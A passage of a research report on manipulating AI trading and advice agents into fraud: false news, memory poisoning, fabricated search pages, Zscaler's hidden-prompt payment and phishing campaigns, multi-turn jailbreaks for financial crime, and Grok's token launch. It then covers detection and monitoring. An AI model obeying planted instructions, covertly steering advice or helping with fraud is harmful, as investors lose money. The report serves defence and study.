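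The linear model also favors the attacker by assuming that all the agents finish buying before the attacker sells, and that nobody else sells into the rise. In practice, other owners of the stock would notice that its price had doubled and might sell. Some of the agents might sell too, since many attach a take-profit order to every purchase. An agent that bought at $1.05 and set its take-profit at $1.20 would sell well before the price reached $2. Stop-loss orders would add to the selling once the price began to fall.

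### Orders that one false post can produce

Wang and Saxena provide the best measurement of how much an agent will buy. They ran their GPT-4o-mini agent day by day through two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each false item meant to encourage buying led it to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, about 80% of its buying power.

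That figure depends on the size of the account. An agent with $1,700 that spent the same share without borrowing would place about $1,400 of orders.

Wang and Saxena infer the rest of their economics. They multiply $16,000 by N, the number of agents reading the post, to get the total orders an attacker could induce. They didn't run a population of agents, so this assumes that every agent has the same money and reacts the same way. They also estimate that each agent's order would cost that agent $5 to $20 by moving the price, and that a trader who bought ahead of the agents could make about N × $10. Both are order-of-magnitude estimates based on an assumed λ. The $5 to $20 range holds only for a stock priced near $1, but the simulation used Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Micron and Devon Energy.

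Wang and Saxena's simulation used historical prices that didn't respond to the agent's orders, so it couldn't show an attacker making money. The attacker in their study had no capital or broker access, so they describe the induced orders as something that "a second, better-resourced adversary could monetize".

Their agents often didn't lose money either. A single false post that encouraged buying changed the final balance by an average of $30. When the false posts continued for the full two months, the agent ended with an average of $1,309 more than it would have had without them, mostly because they forced it into Micron shares that then rose. It also took more risk, and its drawdown was nearly eight percentage points deeper. None of this would matter to an attacker, whose profit depends on the price when they sell, not on the victim's balance two months later.

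A more serious gap is that nobody has tested whether false news would make these agents buy the kind of thinly traded stock used in pump-and-dump schemes. All 15 stocks in the main experiments are heavily traded shares of established companies, and the agent was already considering each one when it read the false news. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent a false story about a different company, the agent changed its decision only 7% of the time. An agent that watches Apple might not pick up a post about an obscure biotech firm. Agents that search the whole market for ideas would be more exposed, unless their owners or brokers restrict what they can buy.

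### The false tweet of 2013

A false post does far more damage when many agents trade on it at once. In the example above, a single agent buying 1,000 shares of the thin stock would raise the price by a fifth of a cent and lose $1 when the price fell back. If 500 agents each bought 1,000 shares together, they would lose $500 each. The total loss grows with the square of the number of shares, because every order makes the next one more expensive. Wang and Saxena's figure of N × $10 leaves this effect out, although they say it would add to the total if the orders arrived within a few seconds of each other.

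Their main precedent is the false Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House, which hackers posted at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013. The main US stock indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. The agency and the White House denied the story, prices recovered just as quickly, and most indexes ended the day higher, according to KQED (2013).

Almost every account of the episode puts the loss at about $136 billion. According to International Business Times, that figure comes from a 0.93% fall in the S&P 500 index, which was worth about $14.6 trillion. The calculation reprices every share in the index at the low point, including shares that nobody sold. Only people who sold during those few minutes lost money, and whoever bought from them gained what they lost.

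The role of automated trading in the fall is also less certain than people usually assume. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that one tweet can't explain the fall by itself. It lists about 4,000 reposts in under a minute, the spread of high-speed automated trading, and investors' trust in the Associated Press as likely causes, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* notes that the algorithms worked as their designers intended, but that their exact workings are unknown. Nobody can separate the programs' selling from that of frightened people without knowing which firms' programs read the tweet and what they sold.

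It isn't clear that the hackers wanted to make money. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* leaves open whether they even meant to disturb the market. To profit, they would have had to bet before 1:07 that the market would fall, then close the bet within a few minutes.

A similar swing happened on 7 April 2025 without a hacker. A false report that the White House would pause most new tariffs for 90 days seems to have started when one person misread an official's comment, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after a denial.

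Prices moved much further in these episodes than in the worked example, where a heavily traded stock hardly moves. The linear model assumes that only the agents react and that everyone else goes on offering to buy and sell as before. In 2013 and 2025, the people and programs on the other side of the trade saw the same report and changed their prices too, so prices could move a long way on relatively few trades. A story that fools only AI agents would have to move the price through their orders alone, and any trader who knew it was false would have a good reason to sell to them.

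### How many agents would react together

Wang and Saxena argue that AI agents will react more uniformly than people do. Human traders read the same news and disagree about it, so a buyer can usually find a seller. Agents share feeds, and they also share a small number of models with similar training. The best evidence is the test in which the same unlabelled false headlines swayed all four models, from three companies.

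However, those four models received the same prompt and the same market data. Real owners give their agents different strategies, holdings and risk tolerances, and such differences changed the results substantially in Wang and Saxena's tests. If some agents bought and others sold in response to the same story, their orders would partly cancel out. Agents that check the news at different times would spread their orders over hours, giving other traders time to sell to them and readers time to discover that the story was false.

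The number of agents exposed to any one story is unknown. Wang and Saxena found no published estimate of how many automated readers reacted to the 2013 tweet, and they leave open how many agents an attack would need to be worthwhile or to set off a wider crash. Robinhood has published its number of agentic accounts, but the total doesn't show how many of them run on the same model, subscribe to the same data feed or follow the same stock. Many people also build private agents on other brokers' systems, and those whose agents are profitable have a reason to keep them secret.

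A broker that supplies the model, the data feed and the account could count the overlap among its own customers. An attacker can use only the agents that would receive the story, treat it as true, have cash available and be allowed to buy the stock, which are far fewer than the total. Thousands of agents might meet those conditions for a large company, but their orders would barely move the price. Moving an obscure company's stock might take only 500 agents, but fewer than 500 may be monitoring it.

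## How a compromised agent promotes fraudulent financial products

An attacker who can't find 500 agents able to buy an obscure stock can instead use an agent to recommend it to people. An agent that trades through a broker can buy only the products the broker offers, but a person who trusts the agent's advice can also send savings to a fake exchange or buy a token that no broker would list.

A compromised agent might recommend a fraudulent investment privately to its own user, endorse one to a public following, or create one. Researchers have shown in tests that outsiders can steer an agent's recommendations, and security companies have found websites that try to do so. But nobody appears to have documented an investor who lost money because an outsider steered an AI agent's advice.

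### Planted preferences in an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had been adding a second request to these buttons, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves the second request to its memory, that request can affect its answers in later conversations unrelated to the website.

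In this form of memory poisoning, the user's click submits the instruction as the user's own message, so an assistant that ignores commands in the web pages it reads might still obey it. When the user asks where to invest weeks later, the assistant treats the saved entry as the user's own preference and gives what looks like an ordinary answer. The user has probably forgotten the click by then.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. One asked assistants to treat a financial blog as the go-to source on crypto and finance. All the companies were real businesses, not scammers. Microsoft counted attempts, not how often they changed an assistant's memory or led to bad recommendations. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked.

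Microsoft also describes a hypothetical business owner whose poisoned assistant plays down the risks of crypto and recommends investing all of the company's reserves. The market then crashes and the business fails. A fraudster might find it easier to exploit the comment sections that, as Microsoft mentions elsewhere, many of these websites have. An assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust a stranger's comment on it, so the fraudster would only need to post a comment.

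### Fabricated sources in web searches

An attacker can also change what the assistant finds when it searches the web, without altering its memory. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models, using 44 questions split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the top search results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted an attack as successful if the assistant recommended it.

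| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in one page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claims in one page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for one page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that build on one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |
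| **All attacks** | **13.4%** | **31.4%** |

As in the trading experiments, false evidence worked much better than planted instructions. Attacks also worked better with more apparent sources. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one supporting page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. A user who sees an institution, a news site and a forum all cited for one investment would reasonably assume the assistant had cross-checked it, though one person may have written all three pages.

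The choice of model made the biggest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's product in none of its 264 attacked runs, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8%. Legal and technology questions were the most vulnerable on average, so the table may overstate the risk for finance. Chen and colleagues assumed that the fabricated pages had already reached the top search results, but a real attacker would first have to get them there.

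GPT-5.4-mini did far worse when the product was an add-on for an AI agent. In 18 tests with three fabricated sources, it recommended installing an invented add-on 17 times. GPT-5.5 did so 16 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Trading was one of the six kinds of work these add-ons claimed to do, so a user who followed the bad advice could end up with a hijacked trading agent. But Claude's caution also made it unhelpful in a related test with no attack, where it failed to give a useful answer to any of ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework.

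### The two campaigns that Zscaler found

Attackers have already put similar material on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns.

The first attack used a fake software documentation page. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the page offered human visitors the same payment options. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the agent could pay directly, the scam did not require a person to believe its advice.

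The second campaign is closer to investment fraud. It imitated DeBank, a website where people track their crypto holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site's address to AI models as the authoritative one. If an assistant accepted this, a user who asked for the DeBank login page could get a link to the fake site and would see only the assistant's answer and a familiar brand name.

Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses for DeBank were trustworthy. When given both the real site and the fake one, no model accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given it alongside other web sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else. The question told the models to judge whether each site was trustworthy, so they may have accepted the fake site less often than they would in response to an ordinary request for a link.

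Zscaler's own report doesn't show that the campaigns caused financial losses, although the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says they did. The report identifies no victim of either site. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from tests with no real money at risk. The crypto address on the licence page had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested there, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks.

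### Why steered advice looks independent

A chatbot chooses products and describes them in the same voice it uses for everything else, whereas a search engine can show adverts separately from other results, and people know that a shop wants to sell them something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each picked a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

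| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

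A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but participants still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

Most participants kept their book when they could swap it for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points.

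People may be more careful with their savings than with a free book, because choosing the wrong book does little harm. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's standing instructions. An outsider would need access to the operator's control panel to do the same, and planting a memory or fabricating a few web pages would probably give them less control.

Asking the assistant to justify its recommendation, as Microsoft advises, may not expose the problem. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology. The models gave their steered answers an average of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate AI judge that wasn't told about the attacks gave them 0.30. The judge's low score suggests steered advice often contains warning signs, at least for a reader who looks for them.

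### Agents with a public following

An agent that posts on social media can promote a fraudulent product to all its followers at once. An attacker could alter what it posts by taking over its control panel or by manipulating it through public replies. Followers would see the post come from the agent's real account. Rules on financial promotions may require a human promoter to disclose payment for an endorsement, but the owner of a hijacked agent doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

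In the AIXBT theft, the intruder reportedly had access to the agent's dashboard, and could presumably have used it to recommend a token to everyone who followed the agent's market commentary. There is no confirmed case of an outsider using a hijacked agent in this way.

A public endorsement is easier to notice than a private one, especially if it comes up out of context. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. An agent that already posts about tokens all day could promote a fraudulent token much less noticeably.

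Fraudsters can also exploit an AI's reputation without compromising the AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported that interest in crypto tokens named Grok surged when Elon Musk announced the AI of the same name in November 2023, although Musk had said that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency.

### Getting a model to help with financial crime

An attacker who tries to talk an agent into writing a fraudulent investment pitch has to get past the model's training, which should make it refuse. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such refusals hold up in finance in *Learning to Conceal Risk*. Their attacking model concealed the risk of illegal requests by presenting them as professional inquiries, and adapted them to the target's replies over at most five rounds.

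The researchers used 522 requests covering financial fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, money laundering, tax evasion and ways around regulation. Some came from existing safety tests, and GPT-4o wrote others for financial experts to check. An attack counted as successful only if the target model gave a specific, usable answer that created a regulatory risk. The success rate averaged 93.19% across nine models, and rose to 95.00% when a second, trained model controlled how heavily to disguise each request. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant, but the version with the second model still succeeded against it 78.54% of the time.

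Most of the effect came from the length of the conversation. On GPT-4o, a single question succeeded 43.10% of the time, while the multi-round attack without the controller succeeded 97.51% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, which could have introduced errors, but three people with financial backgrounds reviewed 200 of the GPT-4o conversations and found almost the same success rate.

These numbers don't measure how often an assistant would mislead a customer who isn't trying to get an illegal answer. They are more relevant to agents that talk to strangers in public, and to fraudsters who want a chatbot to help write their material. No investors took part, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

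*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial uses of AI, treats answers that help mislead clients into high-risk products as harmful even when they include standard risk warnings.

### The tokens launched through Grok

An agent can also help create a financial product. On 7 March 2025, a user on X asked Grok to suggest a name and ticker for a token that the crypto agent Bankr could launch. Grok proposed the name DebtReliefBot and the ticker DRB. Its post, which ForkLog quotes, reads like an answer to the user's question and describes the names as short and memorable.

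Accounts differ on who then ordered the launch. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user launched the token through Bankr. Coinglass, reposting a story from The Block, says Bankr acted on Grok's reply. The second account fits better with where the trading fees went, because Grok's wallet received the creator's share. Peaster himself also calls Grok the token's creator. Bankr therefore probably processed Grok's reply as the order, although Grok had only been asked for a name.

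At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could launch a new token. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from the Bankr community sent it the tokens it needed to qualify. The attacker reportedly supplied a missing permission similarly before the DRB transfer of May 2026. Bankr used an automated service called Clanker to create the new token and set up a pool where people could trade it, without an exchange having to review or list it first.

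Buyers saw a public post by Grok, a famous AI, and a blockchain record that linked the DRB token to Grok's wallet. Both were genuine, but neither meant that Grok or xAI had assessed the token as an investment. According to Peaster, DRB's market value reached $38 million within three days before falling back. Users also got Grok to name 16 more tokens, which Bankr launched.

The user who asked for the name didn't receive the creator's fees, so that user, like anyone else, could have profited from the launch only by trading the token, as in a pump-and-dump. Later on 7 March, Peaster writes, a user tried to get money more directly by prompting Grok to hand over about 4 ether in trading fees, worth roughly $8,000. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok.

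The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) found no evidence of direct or indirect harm and attributed the launches to the AI's "newfound autonomy". Autonomy is a poor description of a chatbot that answered users' requests for names. Despite the finding of no harm, anyone who bought DRB near its peak and sold after the price fell lost money, though nobody has published a count of those losses or shown that the people behind DRB deceived its buyers. The launch shows that strangers can get an AI to attach its name to a new token, and a fraudster could do the same.

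### How far people follow AI advice

Fraudsters earn nothing from a recommendation unless someone acts on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to give away real money. In the last experiment, 2,888 people each had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

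Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but a lasting effect would matter less to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

More worryingly, in the same researchers' experiments on political persuasion, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to help about as much as true ones. A fraudulent investment pitch could contain dozens of invented facts, all stated confidently.

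But giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from investing savings. The participants had only just received the money, the charity was real, and nobody promised them a return. The study can't show how many people would check who was selling an investment, ask a relative about it, or stop when a bank questioned the payment.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested manipulation by AI in finance, public policy and health, and found it highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. Part of the gap may come from the comparison material, which worked unusually well in health and so left the AI less room to improve. The ranking is a reason to test financial advice separately, but it doesn't show how often people fall for investment fraud.

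Velez and colleagues found much weaker effects when an AI tried to persuade people covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, the shift was about one percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

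The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income, and after five weeks it had brought up the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

This experiment doesn't measure investment fraud either, because nobody had to buy anything or could lose money. A finance assistant would also have far more opportunities to promote a fraudulent product, since its users bring up investments themselves. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. Those participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift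 of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

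## Detecting a compromised agent

A person who gets bad advice can check it before sending money, but when an agent places its own orders, software or the broker has to do the checking. The first place to look for an attack is the text the agent reads. An attack missed there may still show up in the agent's orders and records, or in a pattern across many accounts.

### Filters on what the agent reads

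An input filter screens each news item or post before it reaches the agent. This is a reasonable defence against planted instructions because they have a recognisable form. A genuine report about a carmaker would not normally address the software reading it or tell it to ignore its rules. Instead of checking the wording, some detectors compare the model's internal activity before and after it reads the text to see whether its task has shifted.

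Newer models still need this help. The September survey by Wang and Saxena cites tests on general-purpose agents in which instructions hidden in data worked 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker refines after seeing what fails, worked 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. A filter that only recognises familiar wording would probably miss many adaptive attacks too.

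False news doesn't have a form of its own. In their October study, Wang and Saxena describe a content filter as a function D(x) that takes a text x and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to let it through. Two of its error rates matter here:

detection rate = P(D(x) = 1 | the report is false)

false-positive rate = P(D(x) = 1 | the report is true)

A false bulletin saying that police arrested a carmaker's chief executive overnight can use the same words as a true one. A filter that checks only the text must treat both the same way. If forgers imitate real bulletins closely enough, a filter that blocks 90% of false arrest reports will also block 90% of true ones.

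Most forgeries are imperfect. The models that Zhang and Stadie tested flagged fabricated passages about twice as often as genuine ones, so the text contained some evidence of fabrication. But an attacker can run a draft through a similar model and rewrite it until the model no longer flags it.

### Signed sources and second sources

A digital signature shows who published a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. Wang and Saxena therefore would not accept posts that people sign themselves. They suggest that the agent act only on claims that the company concerned has signed, such as a filing with an identification number in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. This would stop most invented scandals, but it would also keep the agent from acting on true first reports, because a company has little reason to quickly publish a signed statement about its own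 chief executive's arrest. Wang and Saxena add that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for signed market news.

Checking the source's name on a report is much weaker. The four hoaxes in the September experiment came through the Associated Press's hacked account, fake verified accounts and a press-release wire. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking the source's name would probably have let all four through.

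An agent can wait for a second source before acting on a report. This helps only if the second source got the information independently, but outlets often repeat one another, and one attacker can post through several channels. As the October experiments showed, an agent that merely counts sources is easy to fool.

The September survey also tested corroboration in a simulated market, where every agent held the same stock and could receive the fake headline about an SEC investigation. With 400 agents, the price fell an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point. When the agents refused to act without a second source, it fell 0.1%. This result follows almost directly from the researchers' assumption that no second source would repeat the headline.

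In the more informative runs, corroboration failed for some agents, as it would if another outlet copied the story. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. An agent can protect its own account by checking its sources, but the market is safe only if nearly all agents check theirs.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the carmaker agent owns 20 shares, worth $10 each, when a report of a recall appears. The agent can sell at once for $9.50 or wait ten minutes for a second source. If the report is true, the price will have fallen to $9.40 by then, and waiting costs $2. If the report is false, selling at $9.50 and buying back at $10 costs $10.

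Let q be the share of such reports that are false, c the cost of waiting when a report is true, and L the loss from acting on a false one. Waiting is cheaper on average when

q > c / (c + L)

In this example, that is 2/12, or about 17%. If the price fell faster and waiting cost $10, waiting would be worthwhile only if more than half of the reports were false. An agent that trades once a day has little to lose by waiting, but one that tries to trade on news before others do could lose most of its advantage.

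Many agents are too slow for that ambition. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes more than four minutes per decision. Speed can also hurt owners when many agents are fast. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a true report cut a stock's value by 8%, and 400 agents sold so heavily that the price fell about 10% to 11% below the stock's new value. The agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held the stock.

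### The review of 15 trading systems

The same survey looked for source checks in published designs. Wang and Saxena narrowed 127 candidate papers to 15 that describe an agent making trading decisions at least partly on its own. They rated each design on nine measures of robustness and security. The measure for false information covers four controls: recording where each item came from, requiring a second source, combining inputs in a structured way, and restricting the agent to curated material.

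Seven designs had none of the four. Six earned partial credit for methods such as voting, ranking or debate, and two earned it because their inputs were curated or simulated. According to the paper's abstract, no design combines a record of sources with corroboration. In the detailed results, none of the 15 papers describes even one of these controls.

Some of the partial credit is generous. For example, debate between agents counts towards it, even though a debating team in the October experiments acted on false news about as often as a single agent did.

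A low rating means that the paper doesn't describe a control, but a working system might still have it. Wang and Saxena therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit the code of the seven designs with public code, running each audit three times. The code ratings matched the paper ratings in 39 of 63 cases. FinMem and FinAgent scored better on source checks in their code than in their papers, while QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

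None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, and the review didn't rate brokers' own products, so it provides little information about what Robinhood or Interactive Brokers checks. The review matters more for people who build their own agents, who often start from published code. TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

### Unusual trades and payments

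After an agent acts on a false report, a monitor can look for the effects by comparing the account's recent activity with its past activity. The monitor does not need to know whether the report was true.

A monitor can track an account's turnover, which is the value of its trades divided by the value of the account. An agent that normally trades $200 a day in a $2,000 account has a daily turnover of 10%, so a day at 80%, or $1,600 of trades, would stand out. Rising concentration can reveal an agent that keeps buying one stock. A monitor can also compare each order with the stock's normal trading volume. An order for 1,000 shares is trivial in a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but it is 5% of the daily volume in one that trades 20,000.

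For payments, the most useful sign is a new recipient. FINRA (2025) advises brokers to review wire requests to third parties the customer hasn't paid before. An agent with a crypto wallet could use the same check on new addresses, but the alert has to come before the transfer because nobody can reverse a completed one.

These signals catch only some attacks. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, reversing an agent's instructions made it trade far more often, but poisoning its position files barely changed how concentrated its holdings were. False news can also produce an order that looks normal. Of the 2,730 successful attacks in Wang and Saxena's main October test, 95% changed the agent's action, for example from holding to buying. A monitor would probably not flag one ordinary purchase of a stock the agent already follows.

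An attacker who wants to profit is easier to detect, because a pump-and-dump requires buying a thinly traded stock and a theft requires making a payment to the thief, and most retail agents do neither.

Legitimate changes can also make an agent depart from its usual behavior. An owner may try a new strategy, or an update to the model may make it trade more often. FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. Those logs would help a broker distinguish an update from an attack, though FINRA also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines the possibility that oversight will get harder as AI systems become more capable.

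### Comparing the agent's records with the broker's

Some attacks can be detected without defining normal behaviour, because they leave records that contradict each other. If the agent's record shows 20 shares of the carmaker and the broker's shows 10, one of them is wrong. After each trade, a monitor can compare every position and the cash balance across the two records, allowing for orders still in progress and events such as stock splits. A well-run system should produce very few false alarms.

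The monitor has to get the broker's figures directly. If it used the same tool as the agent, a corrupted tool could give both the same false answer. The agent's own log is not a safe reference either. Four of the code releases in the September review (FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents) save memories or retrieved material and reuse them without checking what was written. In TradingAgents, text from outside could create a false entry that looks like one of the agent's past decisions.

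Like holdings, orders need to be compared, with the agent's decisions checked against what the broker received. If the agent decided to buy 20 shares of the carmaker and the broker received an order for 2,000 shares of something else, the fault lies somewhere between the agent and the broker. This check would expose a tool that alters orders, even when the agent's reasoning contains no errors.

None of this detects false news, because if an agent buys 20 shares in response to an invented story, every record will correctly show the purchase.

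### Why profit is a poor alarm

Many owners will judge an agent mainly by its balance, but Wang and Saxena's two-month campaigns of false news show why the balance can mislead. One campaign pushed the agent to buy a stock, and the other pushed it to sell or stay out. The table compares the agent's result under each campaign with its result on real news, starting from $10,000.

| Stock | Pushed to buy: final balance | Pushed to buy: largest drawdown | Pushed to sell: final balance | Pushed to sell: largest drawdown |
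|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |

Only four of the 12 campaigns left the agent with less money than it would otherwise have had. Drawdown grew in every buying campaign, so it works as a warning for those. In the selling campaigns it fell or stayed the same, so an agent that an attacker keeps out of the market looks cautious.

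A real owner can't see how the agent would have performed on honest news. The account shows only the actual balance, so a profit of $300 looks like success even if the agent would have made $1,000 without the attack.

Ordinary price swings hide a steady loss as well. Suppose an account's value typically moves by 2% a day and an attack costs it 0.1% a day on average. After n days the expected loss is 0.1n%, while random movements typically add up to 2√n%. For the loss to reach twice the typical random movement, n has to satisfy

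0.1n ≥ 2 × 2√n, so n ≥ 1,600

That is more than six years of trading days. The calculation assumes that daily movements are independent, but a more realistic model wouldn't shorten the period from years to weeks.

### Which signs of account takeover still work

Brokers already monitor for hijacked accounts. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-18* (2021) draws on discussions with 20 firms to describe the signs they look for, but it doesn't measure how often each sign reveals a hijacking. The last column of the table below applies the notice's main signs, and one from FINRA's 2025 report, to an agent that an outsider has steered while it uses its owner's valid connection.

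| Warning sign | Thief with a stolen password | Steered agent |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of failed logins | Possible | Absent |
| A new device or location | Likely | Absent |
| "Impossible travel" between two logins | Possible | Absent |
| A changed email address, then a wire to a third party | Possible | Only if the agent has those powers |
| A withdrawal to a newly opened bank account | Possible | Only if the agent can move money |
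| An unusual type of security, such as a low-priced unlisted stock | Possible | Possible |
| Unrelated accounts trading at almost the same time | Possible | Possible |

Impossible travel means two logins from places too far apart for one person to have made both in the time between them. FINRA's example is a login from Cleveland followed 20 minutes later by one from Salt Lake City. This sign could mislead a broker about an agent that hasn't been compromised. If the agent's software runs in a distant data centre while the owner checks the account by phone, the broker may see impossible travel every day.

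The firms considered multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, one of the best protections against account takeover. But it can't stop a compromised agent that its owner has logged in. After a valid login, the remaining signs of compromise are in the account's activity, especially its purchases and where its money goes.

In its report for 2027, FINRA again flags account takeovers and also turns its attention to AI agents, as Almazora (2026) reported in December in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

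### Patterns across accounts

When an agent buys $1,400 of an obscure stock, its owner sees one odd purchase with a plausible reason for it, but the broker can see whether other agents did the same. If five of the broker's 150,000 agents buy that stock on a normal day and 500 buy it one morning, the pattern is obvious even though each order is small.

FINRA treats near-simultaneous trading by seemingly unrelated accounts as a red flag in small-company stock offerings when the trades lack a business purpose or seem designed to inflate the price. It also describes "investment club" scams, which closely resemble an attack that steers many trading agents at once. Fraudsters use social media groups to tell victims when to buy a stock and at what price. The victims log in to their own accounts and place the orders themselves, so login checks show nothing wrong. The coordination is visible only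 by comparing accounts, because the victims buy at similar prices and times while other accounts, presumably the fraudsters', sell.

Some coordinated trading by AI agents is innocent. Hundreds of agents may share a model and a news feed, and a genuine takeover bid would lead many of them to buy the same stock within minutes. A broker that supplies both the agent and its feed could trace the purchases back to the news item that prompted them and check whether it was true. When customers connect outside agents over MCP, the broker sees the orders and tool calls but not necessarily the news that prompted them. Each broker also sees only its own customers' trades, so an attack spread over ten brokers would look much smaller to each one.

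Surveillance has to be fast to prevent losses. In the September simulation, all the agents' orders arrived within four minutes of the fake headline. A review the next morning could still help investigators identify who had bought beforehand and sold into the rise, but FINRA found that some firms didn't review alerts in time and others failed to look for patterns across customers or over several days.

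### The base-rate problem

FINRA also found alert thresholds set too low or too high to identify meaningful activity. Because compromised accounts are rare, any threshold will often either miss too many of them or raise too many false alarms.

Suppose a broker has 1,000,000 accounts with agents, and attackers have compromised 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

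true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alerts involve compromised accounts. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take an investigator about 1,700 hours, and ten compromised accounts would still go unnoticed. A daily check could produce a similar number of alerts each time.

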